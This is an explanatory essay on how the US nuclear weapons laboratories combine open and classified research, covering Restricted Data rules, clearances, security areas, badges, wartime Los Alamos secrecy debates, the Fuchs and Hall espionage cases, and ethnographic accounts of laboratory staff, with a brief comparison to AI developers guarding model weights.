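# Open and Classified Research on One Campus at the US Nuclear Weapons Laboratories

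## The three weapons laboratories and their security rules

Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are the three US national laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons. Their staff design the country's warheads, maintain the existing ones and, at Los Alamos, make some of the parts. Other staff at the same sites do open research, which they publish in journals, present at conferences and share with students and foreign colleagues who hold no security clearance. The US government has kept secret and open research side by side since the 1940s. AI developers that publish part of their research and guard the rest, above all their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), have a related problem and much less experience with it.

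### What the laboratories do and who runs them

Los Alamos opened in northern New Mexico in 1943 to develop the first atomic bombs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *About the Lab* lists its main roles today as designing nuclear weapons, producing them, addressing nuclear threats and doing national security science. The production work is mostly making pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Livermore, founded in California in 1952, is the second design laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026) shows that its fiscal 2026 funding includes $131 million for the W80-4, a cruise-missile warhead, and $151 million for the W87-1, a warhead for land-based missiles. Sandia has its main site in Albuquerque and a smaller one in Livermore. Its engineers develop the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, such as fuzes, firing systems and devices that prevent accidental detonation.

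The federal government owns the laboratories, and private companies operate them under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency that Congress created inside the Department of Energy by a 1999 law. Weapons designers are therefore usually company employees, not civil servants, and must follow the department's security orders because the company's contract incorporates them.

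Livermore's figures for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025), and Sandia's come from Sandia National Laboratories. The Los Alamos headcount comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory and excludes contractors. The Albuquerque Journal reported the Los Alamos budget. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Economic Impact Report*, Livermore's fact sheet and Sandia National Laboratories' fact sheet (2026) list the operators.

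| | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Triad National Security | Lawrence Livermore National Security | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (owned by Honeywell) |
| Employees | 16,487 | 9,340 | 16,320 |
| Funding | $5.28 billion | $3.71 billion | $5.77 billion |
| Share for weapons | 63% in fiscal 2017; 86% of the fiscal 2027 request | 64% | 65% |

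The 63 percent share is Los Alamos National Laboratory's own figure and is nearly a decade old. The 86 percent is a calculation by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), which counted $6 billion for nuclear weapons in a $7 billion budget request. Congress may not appropriate the amount requested, and the group has its own interests. But its parallel chart, *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), puts Sandia at 62.7 percent, close to what Sandia reports for itself, so the method does not look slanted. The rise at Los Alamos is probably real, and pit production probably explains much of it.

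The rest of the money funds different work at each laboratory. At Livermore, the largest items outside the weapons program are $380 million from the Department of Defense, $267 million for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, and $223 million for applied energy research. The Office of Science, the Department of Energy's main funder of basic research, gave Livermore $118 million. Sandia does more work for other agencies, and the Department of Defense alone paid it $1.36 billion. Sandia's advanced science and technology portfolio was $92 million, or 1.6 percent.

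These budget shares don't show how much of the work is classified. Weapons money pays for a good deal of publishable physics, and some of the work for the Department of Defense is surely classified. One 1999 estimate was that 70 to 75 percent of the work was unclassified.

The weapons laboratories do open research partly because weapons work draws on ordinary science. The United States has not held a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so designers rely on computer codes and need experiments to check them against. Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, supplies such data and also serves research on fusion as an energy source. Open research also helps the laboratories recruit, because physicists want to publish and to have colleagues elsewhere who can judge their work. Livermore had 307 postdoctoral researchers and 657 graduate students in fiscal 2025, some of whom may stay.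 Sandia National Laboratories (2026) also lists economic competitiveness among the aims of its fundamental science, and says its research staff collaborate with universities and companies.

### From Restricted Data to need to know

The central category of secret information at the laboratories is Restricted Data, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is the purpose of this part?* defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

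Most government secrets are classified because an official decides to classify them, but a physicist's new idea counts as classified at once if it falls within the definition of Restricted Data. It stays classified until the Department of Energy's Director of Classification rules on it. Work done outside government can also become Restricted Data, but only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy designates it in writing.

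Taken literally, the definition would cover much of nuclear physics. The Code of Federal Regulations' *How is information initially determined to be RD?* limits it by requiring the director to weigh, among other things, whether the information is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If significant doubt remains, the director may not classify the information. Officials also may not use classification to hide an error or spare anyone embarrassment. They begin from a list of presumptions. Basic science, including mathematics, physics and materials science, is presumed to be unclassified. Detailed weapon designs are presumed to be Restricted Data, as are the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if those properties are useful mainly for weapons. An official can still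 argue for an exception in either direction.

Restricted Data comes in three levels, according to the harm that a leak could do:

- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage to national security.
- Secret: serious damage to national security.
- Confidential: undue risk to the common defense and security.

Another category, National Security Information, covers ordinary government secrets, which officials classify under a presidential order. Formerly Restricted Data is also still classified, despite its name. It mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Departments of Energy and Defense have agreed to protect it in much the same way as National Security Information.

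Engineers have help applying these rules. Los Alamos has a central office of classification analysts and, according to National Security Science's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), many derivative classifiers throughout the laboratory, who are trained to apply existing guidance to particular documents.

The Department of Energy governs clearances through an order, *Personnel Security* (2022). A Q clearance makes its holder eligible for access to Restricted Data at every level and to the largest quantities of special nuclear material. An L clearance covers smaller quantities of material and Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. An L holder may also see ordinary national security information marked Secret, but not Restricted Data marked Secret.

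Only US citizens aged 18 or over can get either clearance. A non-citizen with rare and urgently needed skills may receive a limited authorization if no qualified citizen is available, but only for information the government could release to that person's own country.

The order also bars a laboratory from requesting clearances to build up a pool of cleared staff, to prepare for classified work that nobody has yet specified, or just to avoid escorting people. A site manager can make an exception where uncleared people could not reasonably avoid seeing classified information by accident. So if a laboratory wants to hire a physicist before it has a classified job for her, it needs to have unclassified work for her to do.

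A clearance only makes a person eligible to see classified information. To get access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their task requires that particular information. The need-to-know rule applies regardless of rank. Members of Congress can see classified information without a background investigation, but they must still have a need to know for each item they request.

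The last category, controlled unclassified information, affects uncleared staff most directly. Its holders may not release it freely, so some unclassified work is not open. Export-controlled technical data is a common example. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Visitor Guide to Smart Security*, a May 2007 leaflet, describes an earlier label, Official Use Only, under which the holder had to judge whether a colleague needed the information. A stricter label, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, is still in use and covers sensitive facts about nuclear materials, weapons and the security of facilities. Reading this information requires authorization and a need to know, but no clearance.

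### The security areas

The laboratories' physical areas are graded in the same way. A 2002 Department of Energy order described the layout as concentric, with the least restrictive requirements on the outside. Another of the department's orders, *Physical Protection Program* (2021), gives the fullest recent definitions, which mostly match the Los Alamos leaflet.

General access areas have minimal security. Members of the public may enter, and signs list the rules they accept by doing so. The next area inward is the property protection area, which exists to protect people, buildings and equipment. The site must have some way to control who enters it. Uncleared staff can work there unescorted, but nobody may store or process classified matter there. The 2007 leaflet has no general access category. At that time, all laboratory property at Los Alamos outside the more guarded areas was a property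 protection area.

Classified work begins in the limited area. People with the right clearance can enter alone, and anyone else needs an escort. A physical barrier surrounds the area, and guards or equipment at the entrances check each arrival. Phones, cameras, private laptops and other devices that can record or transmit are not allowed inside unless the site has approved them in writing. A limited area may also hold modest amounts of special nuclear material.

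Some limited areas at Los Alamos contained exclusion areas, which the leaflet defined as places where "one's mere presence" would be expected to give access to classified information. A visitor can walk down a corridor in an ordinary limited area without learning anything classified, but an exclusion area may have a weapon part on the bench, so entry requires a need to know as well as a clearance. The 2002 order still listed exclusion areas. The 2021 order does not, though it has rules for vaults and vault-type rooms, which serve some of the same purposes.

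The two innermost types of area depend on the amount of nuclear material. A protected area is surrounded by barriers and intrusion sensors and holds the department's Category II material, such as 400 grams to 2 kilograms of plutonium metal. Access to this material requires at least an L clearance. A material access area lies within a protected area and holds Category I material, which means 2 kilograms or more of plutonium metal, or any assembled weapon. Access to that material requires a Q clearance. Guards must inspect all people, vehicles and bags entering or leaving either area.

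In August 2026 the Department of Energy replaced the 2021 order containing these definitions with a shorter one, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), which has no list of area types. Each site now sets out its own barriers, badges and screening in a security plan that a federal official must approve. The stated aim is to match protection to risk and drop uniform requirements. Older requirements stay in force wherever they are part of an operator's contract, until the contract is changed, so the familiar names are likely to last for a while. But limited areas at Livermore and Sandia could come to differ more than they do now.

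### Two people at work

Two colleagues at one site might both be US citizens interested in how metals behave under pressure. One is a physicist six months into her postdoctoral post who has no clearance, and the other is a warhead designer with a Q clearance.

Her office and experiment are in a property protection area. Under the 2007 Los Alamos rules, she could keep her own phone there, but she could not take photographs without approval or connect the phone to a laboratory computer. She reads journals and works on her own data. One of her files contains export-controlled details of an instrument. She may use those details but not post them online.

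An employee with a Q clearance leaves his phone outside the limited area, then swipes his badge and enters a PIN to get in. He spends the morning on Secret Restricted Data about the warhead assigned to him. A team down the corridor works on a different warhead. His clearance covers everything in that team's safe, but he may not read it because his task does not require it. If he had to handle a plutonium component, he would go into a material access area and be searched on the way in and out.

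They meet for lunch in the cafeteria, back in the property protection area. They can talk about her measurements, the mathematics behind them and the properties of plutonium at room temperature. They can probably also discuss the date and approximate yield of an old test in Nevada, because officials presume that information is unclassified. He cannot tell her which pressures matter for his warhead. Even hinting that she should try a higher pressure might reveal classified information, so a careful designer would ask a classifier first.

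In the afternoon she has a meeting inside the limited area. She leaves her phone behind, an escort stays with her throughout, and the people she meets have to put away their classified papers and be careful what they say. The laboratory reviews her draft article before it goes to a journal. Once it is published, he can use her numbers in a classified calculation, but he may not be able to tell her how well they worked.

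## Wartime Los Alamos: free discussion inside a guarded site

In 1943 the two colleagues in the cafeteria would both have needed clearances, like everyone else who worked at Los Alamos. The laboratory published none of its research during the war, and people there argued about the narrower question of how much one cleared scientist could tell another.

### Groves and Oppenheimer

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted each group to know only its own task. This policy, called compartmentalization, limited what a spy or a careless talker could give away. It already applied at the project's other sites. Physicists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own part of the work. Production workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, did not know what their product was for, as Seidel explains in *Here's your damned organization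 chart*. The historian Alex Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1 percent of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's 2021 review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy.

Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Groves that there would be no technical progress unless scientists could talk freely across specialties. He also took secrecy seriously. At a March 1943 planning meeting, he called it the "one great problem" and warned that if the scientists mishandled it, the authorities would clamp down so hard that many of them would leave. Los Alamos National Laboratory published the minutes of that meeting in 1983.

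Groves at first planned to make the scientists military officers. Oppenheimer accepted this, but the people he was recruiting objected. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, then working on radar at MIT, thought a military laboratory was a bad place to do research, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves co-signed a letter promising that Los Alamos would stay civilian through 1943. He reserved the right to militarize it later but never did. Bacher joined and ran experimental physics, while Rabi agreed only to consult.

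Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, still found the security rules intolerable and resigned on April 26, 1943, within weeks of the laboratory's opening. According to Seidel, he told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant working with "three hands tied behind your back". Condon's main worry was contact with the project's other sites, and Groves conceded very little on this.

Groves conceded more inside the laboratory. Hans Bethe, the head of theoretical physics, suggested a weekly technical colloquium, and Oppenheimer started one in May. Groves objected that it was a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and that people who understood the whole problem would understand why they had to keep it secret. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a compromise that admitted scientists but not technicians. Groves also forbade discussion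 of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, and of production schedules, although Los Alamos badly needed to know them.

Under Oppenheimer's rules for documents, anyone could read a paper if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. A group leader could grant access to a particular item, and a division leader could grant general access to any cleared person. Nobody regulated conversation, though people were urged to think before they spoke.

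In return the residents put up with severe isolation. One fence enclosed the technical area and another the whole town. Until the fall of 1944, residents could leave the immediate area only on laboratory business or in an emergency. Army agents watched the nearby towns. According to Truslow (1973), in *Manhattan District History*, the official account of the site's nonscientific side, mail censorship began after a rumor that someone was secretly opening letters. Groves investigated and found no censorship, but since the subject had come up, the authorities decided to introduce it.

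Some of these controls worked badly. Wind set off the alarm on the technical area's fence so often that the guards stopped using the alarm in January 1945. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, liked to walk out through the gate and return through a hole in the fence, until a sergeant noticed that he kept leaving but never came back in through the gate.

### Who wore a white badge

The laboratory's own histories agree that badges sorted people by access, but they disagree about details. Truslow describes two colors without naming them. One was for scientific staff, group leaders and other key people. The other was for less central technical workers, construction workers and clerks. Piccolo (2022), in *Guarding Science*, writes as an archivist at Los Alamos and describes three types:

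- White round buttons with blue passes, the highest level, for scientific and administrative staff and their secretaries.
- Bronze buttons with white passes, for steam-plant operators.
- White oblong buttons with letters on them, for official visitors.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The Faces of Project Y*, gives a different list, and a clearer account of what each color allowed:

| Badge | Typical wearers | Access |
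|---|---|---|
| White | Scientists | All the work at Los Alamos, and the colloquium |
| Red | Technicians, secretaries | Some technical information, in narrow compartments |
| Blue | Clerks, warehouse workers | Classified information, but nothing technical |
| Yellow | Guards | Entry to technical areas, but no classified information |

Differences in secretaries' jobs may explain why the sources conflict over their badges. A division leader's secretary needed wide access to type secret reports, while a warehouse clerk didn't. Wellerstein notes that Laura Fermi, wife of the physicist Enrico Fermi, worked as a clerical assistant and had a blue badge. The laboratory's archive still holds a wartime schedule of the badge categories, which Piccolo mentions in *Physical Lab Security* (2021), an earlier version of her article. The sources agree that scientists wore white badges.

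Only "staff members" could attend the colloquium, meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training in their field. The laboratory asked a council of its own group leaders to draw up the criteria, so scientists had a large say in who could hear nearly everything. The colloquium met on Tuesday nights in one of the town's two theaters. Anyone who went regularly would have had a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress, although speakers sometimes left out numbers that would be useful to an enemy.

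### What the discussion was worth

Implosion is the best case for wide discussion. The method uses explosives to squeeze a sphere of plutonium until it can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most people at Los Alamos expected to use a gun, which would fire one piece of nuclear material into another. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer, who was almost alone in thinking implosion the better method, presented the first serious theoretical analysis of it at a meeting on ordnance in late April 1943. The laboratory started work on implosion almost immediately as a fallback, and it was the dominant program by the end of the war, after the gun proved unusable for plutonium.

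E. L. Rose, a gun expert from a machine-tool company, attended the same conferences as a member of a review committee. He pointed out that this gun did not have to be durable, so it could be small and light enough to fit in a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr arrived in December 1943 and found that people, under the pressure of daily problems, had neglected the fission process itself. His questions prompted new experiments. Another visitor, the British physicist Geoffrey Taylor, taught the laboratory's nuclear physicists about fluid flow, including that a boundary becomes unstable when a light material pushes a heavy one. This instability affected the design of the implosion bomb.

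None of this proves that the colloquium was necessary. Groves could have cleared Rose for the gun and Taylor for implosion and told them nothing else. David Hawkins, who wrote the laboratory's official wartime history, thought the colloquium was "less a means of providing information" than a way to keep up a sense of common effort. But restricting information this way works only if someone knows beforehand who will have something useful to say. Nobody had assigned Bohr the questions he found neglected, and a manager who shared the majority view of implosion might not have invited Neddermeyer's analysis.

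Stronger evidence comes from the cases where Groves did restrict information. In mid-1943 only three people at Los Alamos were to receive estimates of when large amounts of uranium and plutonium would arrive, and the estimates were vague and contradictory. The laboratory's governing board complained that it could not schedule research and that needless delays would follow. John Manley, a physicist who had helped plan the laboratory, explained the problem to Groves in a letter that Los Alamos National Laboratory has published. He could not divide a small sample of plutonium among experiments without knowing when the next one would come and how big it would be. Los Alamos also learned "somewhat by accident" that another part of the project had made uranium hydride, which then looked promising as a bomb material. In November 1943 Oppenheimer finally got permission to visit Oak Ridge.

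Oppenheimer's claim that informed people keep secrets better is harder to support. Diana Hollis, who heads the Los Alamos classification office, told National Security Science that the project succeeded because it had "a true classification culture". That seems generous, since night patrols at wartime Los Alamos picked up about thirty unsecured documents a week and at least two of the scientists were spies.

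### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

Klaus Fuchs, a German theoretical physicist and communist who had taken refuge in Britain, came to Los Alamos with the British mission, which also brought Taylor. He did important calculations on the first bombs and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about their design. British authorities arrested him in 1950. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the laboratory in 1947, was stunned. Shapin quotes Lilienthal as saying that Fuchs had been "in the middle" of things, not on the edge.

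Narrower access probably would not have stopped Fuchs. He was calculating how the weapons would behave, so he would have learned much of the design even under the strictest need-to-know rule. Such a rule might have kept him from learning what other groups were doing. Shapin notes that Fuchs seems to have known little about plutonium production, one of the subjects Groves worked hardest to keep separate. Keeping the sites separate may well have protected some information, even though it slowed the work.

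Groves's rule would probably have done more against Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, who had graduated from Harvard at 18. Hall gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and several processes for purifying plutonium. It seems unlikely that a junior physicist's job required all of that information. Hall and Fuchs did not know about each other, and according to the Department of Energy, Hall's material was an important confirmation of what Fuchs had supplied. Wide access lets many people describe the same device, so a foreign government can check one spy's report against another's.

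Compartmentalization did not stop leaks elsewhere, though. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). That total covers every site, so it can't show whether leaks were worse at Los Alamos than at Oak Ridge.

Better vetting was the more direct way to guard against a spy like Fuchs, but it also had drawbacks. Clearances were already slow, and from September 1943 the laboratory supplemented them where necessary by having members vouch for one another's loyalty. Vouching was a weak defense against Fuchs because, as Wellerstein puts it, nobody suspected him. Groves knew that some of his scientists had communist connections, but he did not treat left-wing views as proof of disloyalty, and he realized that harsh political tests would damage the project. After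 Fuchs's arrest, the government tightened both vetting and compartmentalization. Shapin argues that this put the weapons program at risk just when the laboratories were starting on thermonuclear weapons and needed all the talented people they could find.

Oppenheimer's arrangement still looks right for a wartime project racing a possible German bomb, even given the espionage of Fuchs and Hall. Germany did not get the secrets, and speed mattered most. The arrangement is less clearly right for a long competition with the Soviet Union, in which a stolen design stays valuable for years. It is uncertain how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. Many American scientists had thought that another country might build a bomb in as little as five years, and the Soviet Union tested one after four.

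### A classified community after 1945

When the war ended, many of the senior scientists went back to their universities, and one weekly meeting in a theater could no longer keep everyone informed. In its place, Westwick (2000) writes in *Secret Science*, a "classified community" grew up at the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees. He argues that scientists accepted it partly out of patriotism and partly because it was a practical way to keep working during the Cold War.

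Secret conferences, secret publications and advisory committees each replaced something in ordinary science. At a secret conference, cleared people from different institutions could hear results and criticize them. In 1946, for example, a conference at Los Alamos reviewed the small wartime effort on thermonuclear weapons. Secret publications let scientists build on a result without knowing its author, and gave the author some credit, at least among readers with access. The committees partly replaced informal contacts and peer review. A physicist who sat on panels advising two laboratories could notice that both had the same problem. Groves's review committee had already shown the value of this in 1943. Its members came from outside, saw the whole program, and recommended that Los Alamos start engineering work sooner and purify its own plutonium.

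Consultants also kept the universities connected to the weapons work. Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor, said in a 1954 statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science (1983) that many senior wartime scientists had come back as consultants, often for months at a time.

But the system could include only people whom somebody had thought to clear, and even those people missed a lot. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the Manhattan Project. According to Shapin, physicists who had worked on the bomb learned from it for the first time much of what had gone on outside their own specialty. Soviet scientists also read it avidly.

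Secret publications could not replace the wider scientific public. In *Secret science*, Manley (1950), a Los Alamos veteran, observed that considerable parts of physics, chemistry, mathematics and even medicine were advancing in legally imposed secrecy. Foreign colleagues and uncleared graduate students could not find mistakes in papers they were not allowed to read. Scientists themselves judged which papers the government could release, and Manley wrote partly for authors who were tired of waiting.

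Secrecy also kept the laboratory from fully defending itself in public. In 1954 two journalists published a book on the hydrogen bomb that Bradbury took as accusing Los Alamos of stalling, and even of disloyalty. He replied that the laboratory had never stopped thermonuclear work and that its progress on fission bombs had made the hydrogen bomb possible. He may have been right, but he could not describe the laboratory's accomplishments in detail because they were Top Secret, so readers without clearances had to trust either him or the journalists.

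The town of Los Alamos took down its outer fence on February 18, 1957, although some residents objected because they felt safer behind it. For a time, a drive-in burger restaurant occupied the site of the main guard station. The technical areas kept their checkpoints and badges.

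## Badges, clearances and status among laboratory staff

At wartime Los Alamos, a white badge admitted its wearer to the weekly colloquium. Badges at the weapons laboratories still control who can go where, and they show others whether the wearer has a clearance. Debra Rosenthal's *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990) and Hugh Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* (1996) draw on interviews with laboratory staff to describe how secrecy affected people's careers and private lives toward the end of the Cold War.

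### What a badge decides

Sandia National Laboratories has published the most detail about its badges. Most of its staff carry a federal credential, and anyone without one wears a local badge. Sandia's *Comprehensive Security Briefing* shows different local badges for uncleared, L-cleared and Q-cleared people, and a red one for uncleared foreign nationals. Its *Initial Security Briefing* (2025) sets out the access rules for each group, including those for vault-type rooms, which are hardened rooms for classified material.

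| Badge holder | Property protection area | Limited area | Vault-type room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | Alone | Alone | Alone if on the access list, otherwise with an escort |
| Uncleared US citizen | Alone | With an escort | With an escort |
| Uncleared foreign national | With an approved plan and an escort | With an approved plan and an escort | No entry |

The plan lists the places a foreign national will go and the people who may escort them. Any suitably cleared colleague who knows the local procedures can escort an uncleared American to a meeting in a limited area, but a foreign postdoc cannot attend unless someone listed in the plan is available.

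Sandia's escorts must be US citizens. They wear a card marked E, and the people they escort wear one marked U. Sandia National Laboratories' *Comprehensive Security Briefing* (2012) limited each escort to eight uncleared people and required the escort to make sure beforehand that they would not see anything classified. Escorting takes up a lot of cleared people's time. At Technical Area 55, the plutonium site at Los Alamos, a contractor supplies teams of Q-cleared escorts for uncleared workers, visitors and vendors, according to Banda Group International's *Security Escort Services, Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

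Los Alamos also gives foreign nationals red badges. The laboratory's *Subcontractor Training* asks them to identify themselves to the training office before they come in for a test, because they have to use a computer on a particular network, which may change the time or place of the test. During the war, red was the color for technicians and secretaries, so the meaning of a badge color depends on the site and the date.

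Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Security and Site Access Provisions* (2024), which sets rules for subcontractors, requires everyone inside the perimeter fence to have a badge, except in the general access areas. Foreign nationals also need written approval. Uncleared subcontractors working in a limited area must give three business days' notice and estimate how long the job will take. According to the laboratory's *Foreign National Investigators*, from about 2009, one laser facility required its foreign users to have Building 174 listed on their badges. The facility also restricted their use of computers, but expected to lift those restrictions by that September.

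Badges in the 1980s also depended on the wearer's employer. Under the Department of Energy's *Issuance, Control, and Use of Badges, Passes, and Credentials* (1988), the department's own employees had a badge that showed their clearance level and got them into most of its facilities, while contractors' employees had a different one. Laboratory scientists work for contractors, so a federal official and a Livermore physicist with the same clearance would have worn different badges. At Sandia, contractor employees now commonly carry the federal credential.

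Clearance and citizenship also affect small routines. Sandia employees may carry their own phones in the hallways and break rooms of ordinary limited areas, with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth off, but visitors must leave theirs outside. An uncleared colleague can join a lunch in a cafeteria outside the limited area, but needs an escort to eat in a break room inside it. Everyone has to swipe in separately. In 2011 a Sandia employee could still let another person in by vouching for them, and was then responsible for that person's actions. Sandia now forbids vouching, as does Los Alamos.

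Making clearances visible is useful because a designer who walks into a meeting needs to know at once whether anyone there is uncleared. A red badge makes this easier to tell. Sandia's 2012 briefing warned that "carelessness is as big a threat as spies". But a badge can't show whether its wearer has a need to know. According to the Department of Energy's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Access Instructions*, staff from other sites who register their federal credentials at Livermore still need separate need-to-know authorization for its vault-type rooms.

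*The State* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that more than 170 Livermore badges for restricted areas were missing. A laboratory official called this "an excellent record" because it was less than 1 percent of the 19,300 badges issued since 1985. The rate was low, but a thief could use a single missing badge. By 2011, Sandia's limited areas typically required a PIN as well as a badge.

### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

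Hugh Gusterson is a British anthropologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons in San Francisco in the 1980s. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he debated a Livermore scientist at a local high school and was surprised by how strongly the man believed his work was honorable. Three years later, in 1987, Gusterson moved to Livermore as a graduate student to study the people who did that work. He recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* that his dissertation committee let him drop a plan for fieldwork in Africa.

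He had no clearance and could not watch the scientists at work, so he got to know them outside the laboratory. In a 2008 radio interview with the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, he said he had lived for two years in three houses with people who worked there. He went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball and baseball teams. He had expected a foreigner asking about a top-secret laboratory to have a very hard time, and was startled that people accepted him. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) puts the length of the fieldwork at two and a half years.

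Gusterson's book *Nuclear Rites* therefore rests on interviews rather than participant observation, as Yee (1998) points out in a review of the same title. Gusterson talked mainly to weapons scientists, most of them physicists, and also studied local churches and the antinuclear movement. About three-quarters of the scientists he interviewed were active Christians, and they included liberals who had protested against the Vietnam War. By February 2002 he had recorded more than 100 interviews with weapons scientists, according to MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002), but that total may include interviews done after the book came out.

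Gusterson could not check what people told him about their daily work, much of which they were not free to describe. They could talk freely about what it was like to go through a security investigation or to keep secrets from their families. He warned that memories are not objective evidence. His book ends with fourteen pages of comments by nine of the people he had studied, including laboratory staff and antinuclear activists.

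### Waiting for a clearance

Anthropologists use the term "rite of passage" for a ceremony or ordeal that moves a person from one social position to another. Typically the person leaves the old position, spends time in between and then joins the new group. Gusterson thought getting a Q clearance worked much the same way. The official purpose of the investigation is to decide whether the government can trust someone with secrets, but he argued that it also changes how new scientists see themselves.

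The clearance investigation is intrusive. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, federal investigators, often from the FBI or the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, gather the information, and the Department of Energy may consider anything that bears on whether access would be consistent with national security.

The clearance process is also slow. Rosenthal found that new staff at Los Alamos and Sandia usually got their Q clearance within six months of being hired. Her account appears in *Working with Secrets*, a selection of passages from her book and Gusterson's by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Student Handbook*, which dates from 2009 or earlier, told students to expect several months for an L clearance and longer for a Q. Students had to rely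 on their group leader to start the process.

Until their clearances came, new hires had to work on unclassified tasks outside the limited areas, unless someone escorted them. One historian hired to work on a classified project at Los Alamos was still waiting in the summer of 1994 and could not enter the building where the project supervisor had an office. One August afternoon the secretary phoned to say that the historian's Q clearance had arrived. The historian was to collect a new badge, meet the supervisor at the gate of the main administration building and move into an office inside the fence.

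This is only one person's experience, but it fits Gusterson's description well. The historian already had the job but still could not visit colleagues at their desks.

Gusterson thought that daily secrecy continued what the clearance investigation had begun. He wrote that it "segregates laboratory scientists as a privileged but somewhat isolated elite". He thought it also made them loyal to the group and left them with a vague sense of being watched, so that they started to police themselves. Some, for example, avoided meetings of peace activists because attending might look suspicious.

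One wife first learned what her husband's project was when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. The husband presumably believed he was allowed to describe the project to an uncleared foreigner, so he had been keeping more from his wife than the classification rules required. That is good evidence that secrecy had become a habit, at least for him.

It's harder to show that the clearance process caused such habits. People who apply for weapons work may already be discreet and patriotic. Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the antinuclear movement, says in a passage of *Nuclear Rites* that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces that most employees took the job, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good. Gusterson noted that the laboratory applied its secrecy rules unevenly and that individual scientists interpreted them differently. He also thought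 taking part in nuclear tests did a lot to turn new hires into weapons scientists. A weaker version of his claim seems right: people who wait outside for months and then get in are likely to feel they have joined something select.

### Rosenthal's interviews at Los Alamos and Sandia

Rosenthal's interviewees complained more about inconvenience. A man at Sandia whom she calls Arnold said that when he was working on something highly classified, he had to carry a bundle of papers under his arm if he went to the bathroom. A woman there called the secrecy "a pain in the ass".

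Staff could easily break security rules by accident. Closing a safe but leaving the dial on the last number of the combination was a security infraction. So was having an office radio that contained a tape recorder, or doing classified work on an unshielded computer, because a spy could in theory pick up and decode its electronic emissions. According to Rosenthal, Sandia dismissed employees after three infractions.

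Each of these rules dealt with a real weakness, even if they look petty. A dial left on the last number gives a burglar part of the combination. Sandia's 2012 briefing shows that carelessness was still common two decades later. Staff had left safes open because they didn't test the lock, and had taped passwords to the backs of monitors.

Many of the scientists Rosenthal met made a more serious complaint, that starting classified work had cut them off from science. Some academics refused to send preprints, early copies of their papers, to people who did classified research. One Los Alamos scientist remembered his PhD adviser warning him that he would be lost forever in a secret society.

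A young weapons designer at Los Alamos told Rosenthal, "There's no peer review of the work that's done here." He said that people could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing, and that his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art because they had so little contact with other scientists.

He was disgruntled and hoped to leave, and he probably overstated his case. The laboratories had their own secret conferences, journals and review committees. Gusterson told Caldicott that designers competed to get their ideas past review committees at the Pentagon, and that the winning designs were exploded underground in Nevada. A test could expose a bad design, but it could not show whether the physics behind a successful one was out of date. The reviewers all came from the same small cleared community.

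The designer's complaint is more serious now that the US no longer conducts nuclear tests. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgment. Gusterson writes in his Institute for Advanced Study essay that, when he last visited Livermore, designers attributed their confidence in the stockpile to experiments, supercomputer codes and a high level of agreement among themselves. That agreement is less reassuring to an outsider if the designers all had the same training and nobody else can see their work.

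### Standing inside and outside the fence

At a weapons laboratory during the Cold War, staff needed at least a Q clearance to do the most prestigious work. Cleared designers then gained status by getting their ideas tested. The laboratories conducted about eighteen tests a year in the late 1980s, at up to $50 million each, so few ideas were chosen. Gusterson argues that the tests were a way of ranking people as much as weapons, and that new designers were apprentices until they got a test of their own. A physicist without a clearance could publish many papers and still have no place in this hierarchy.

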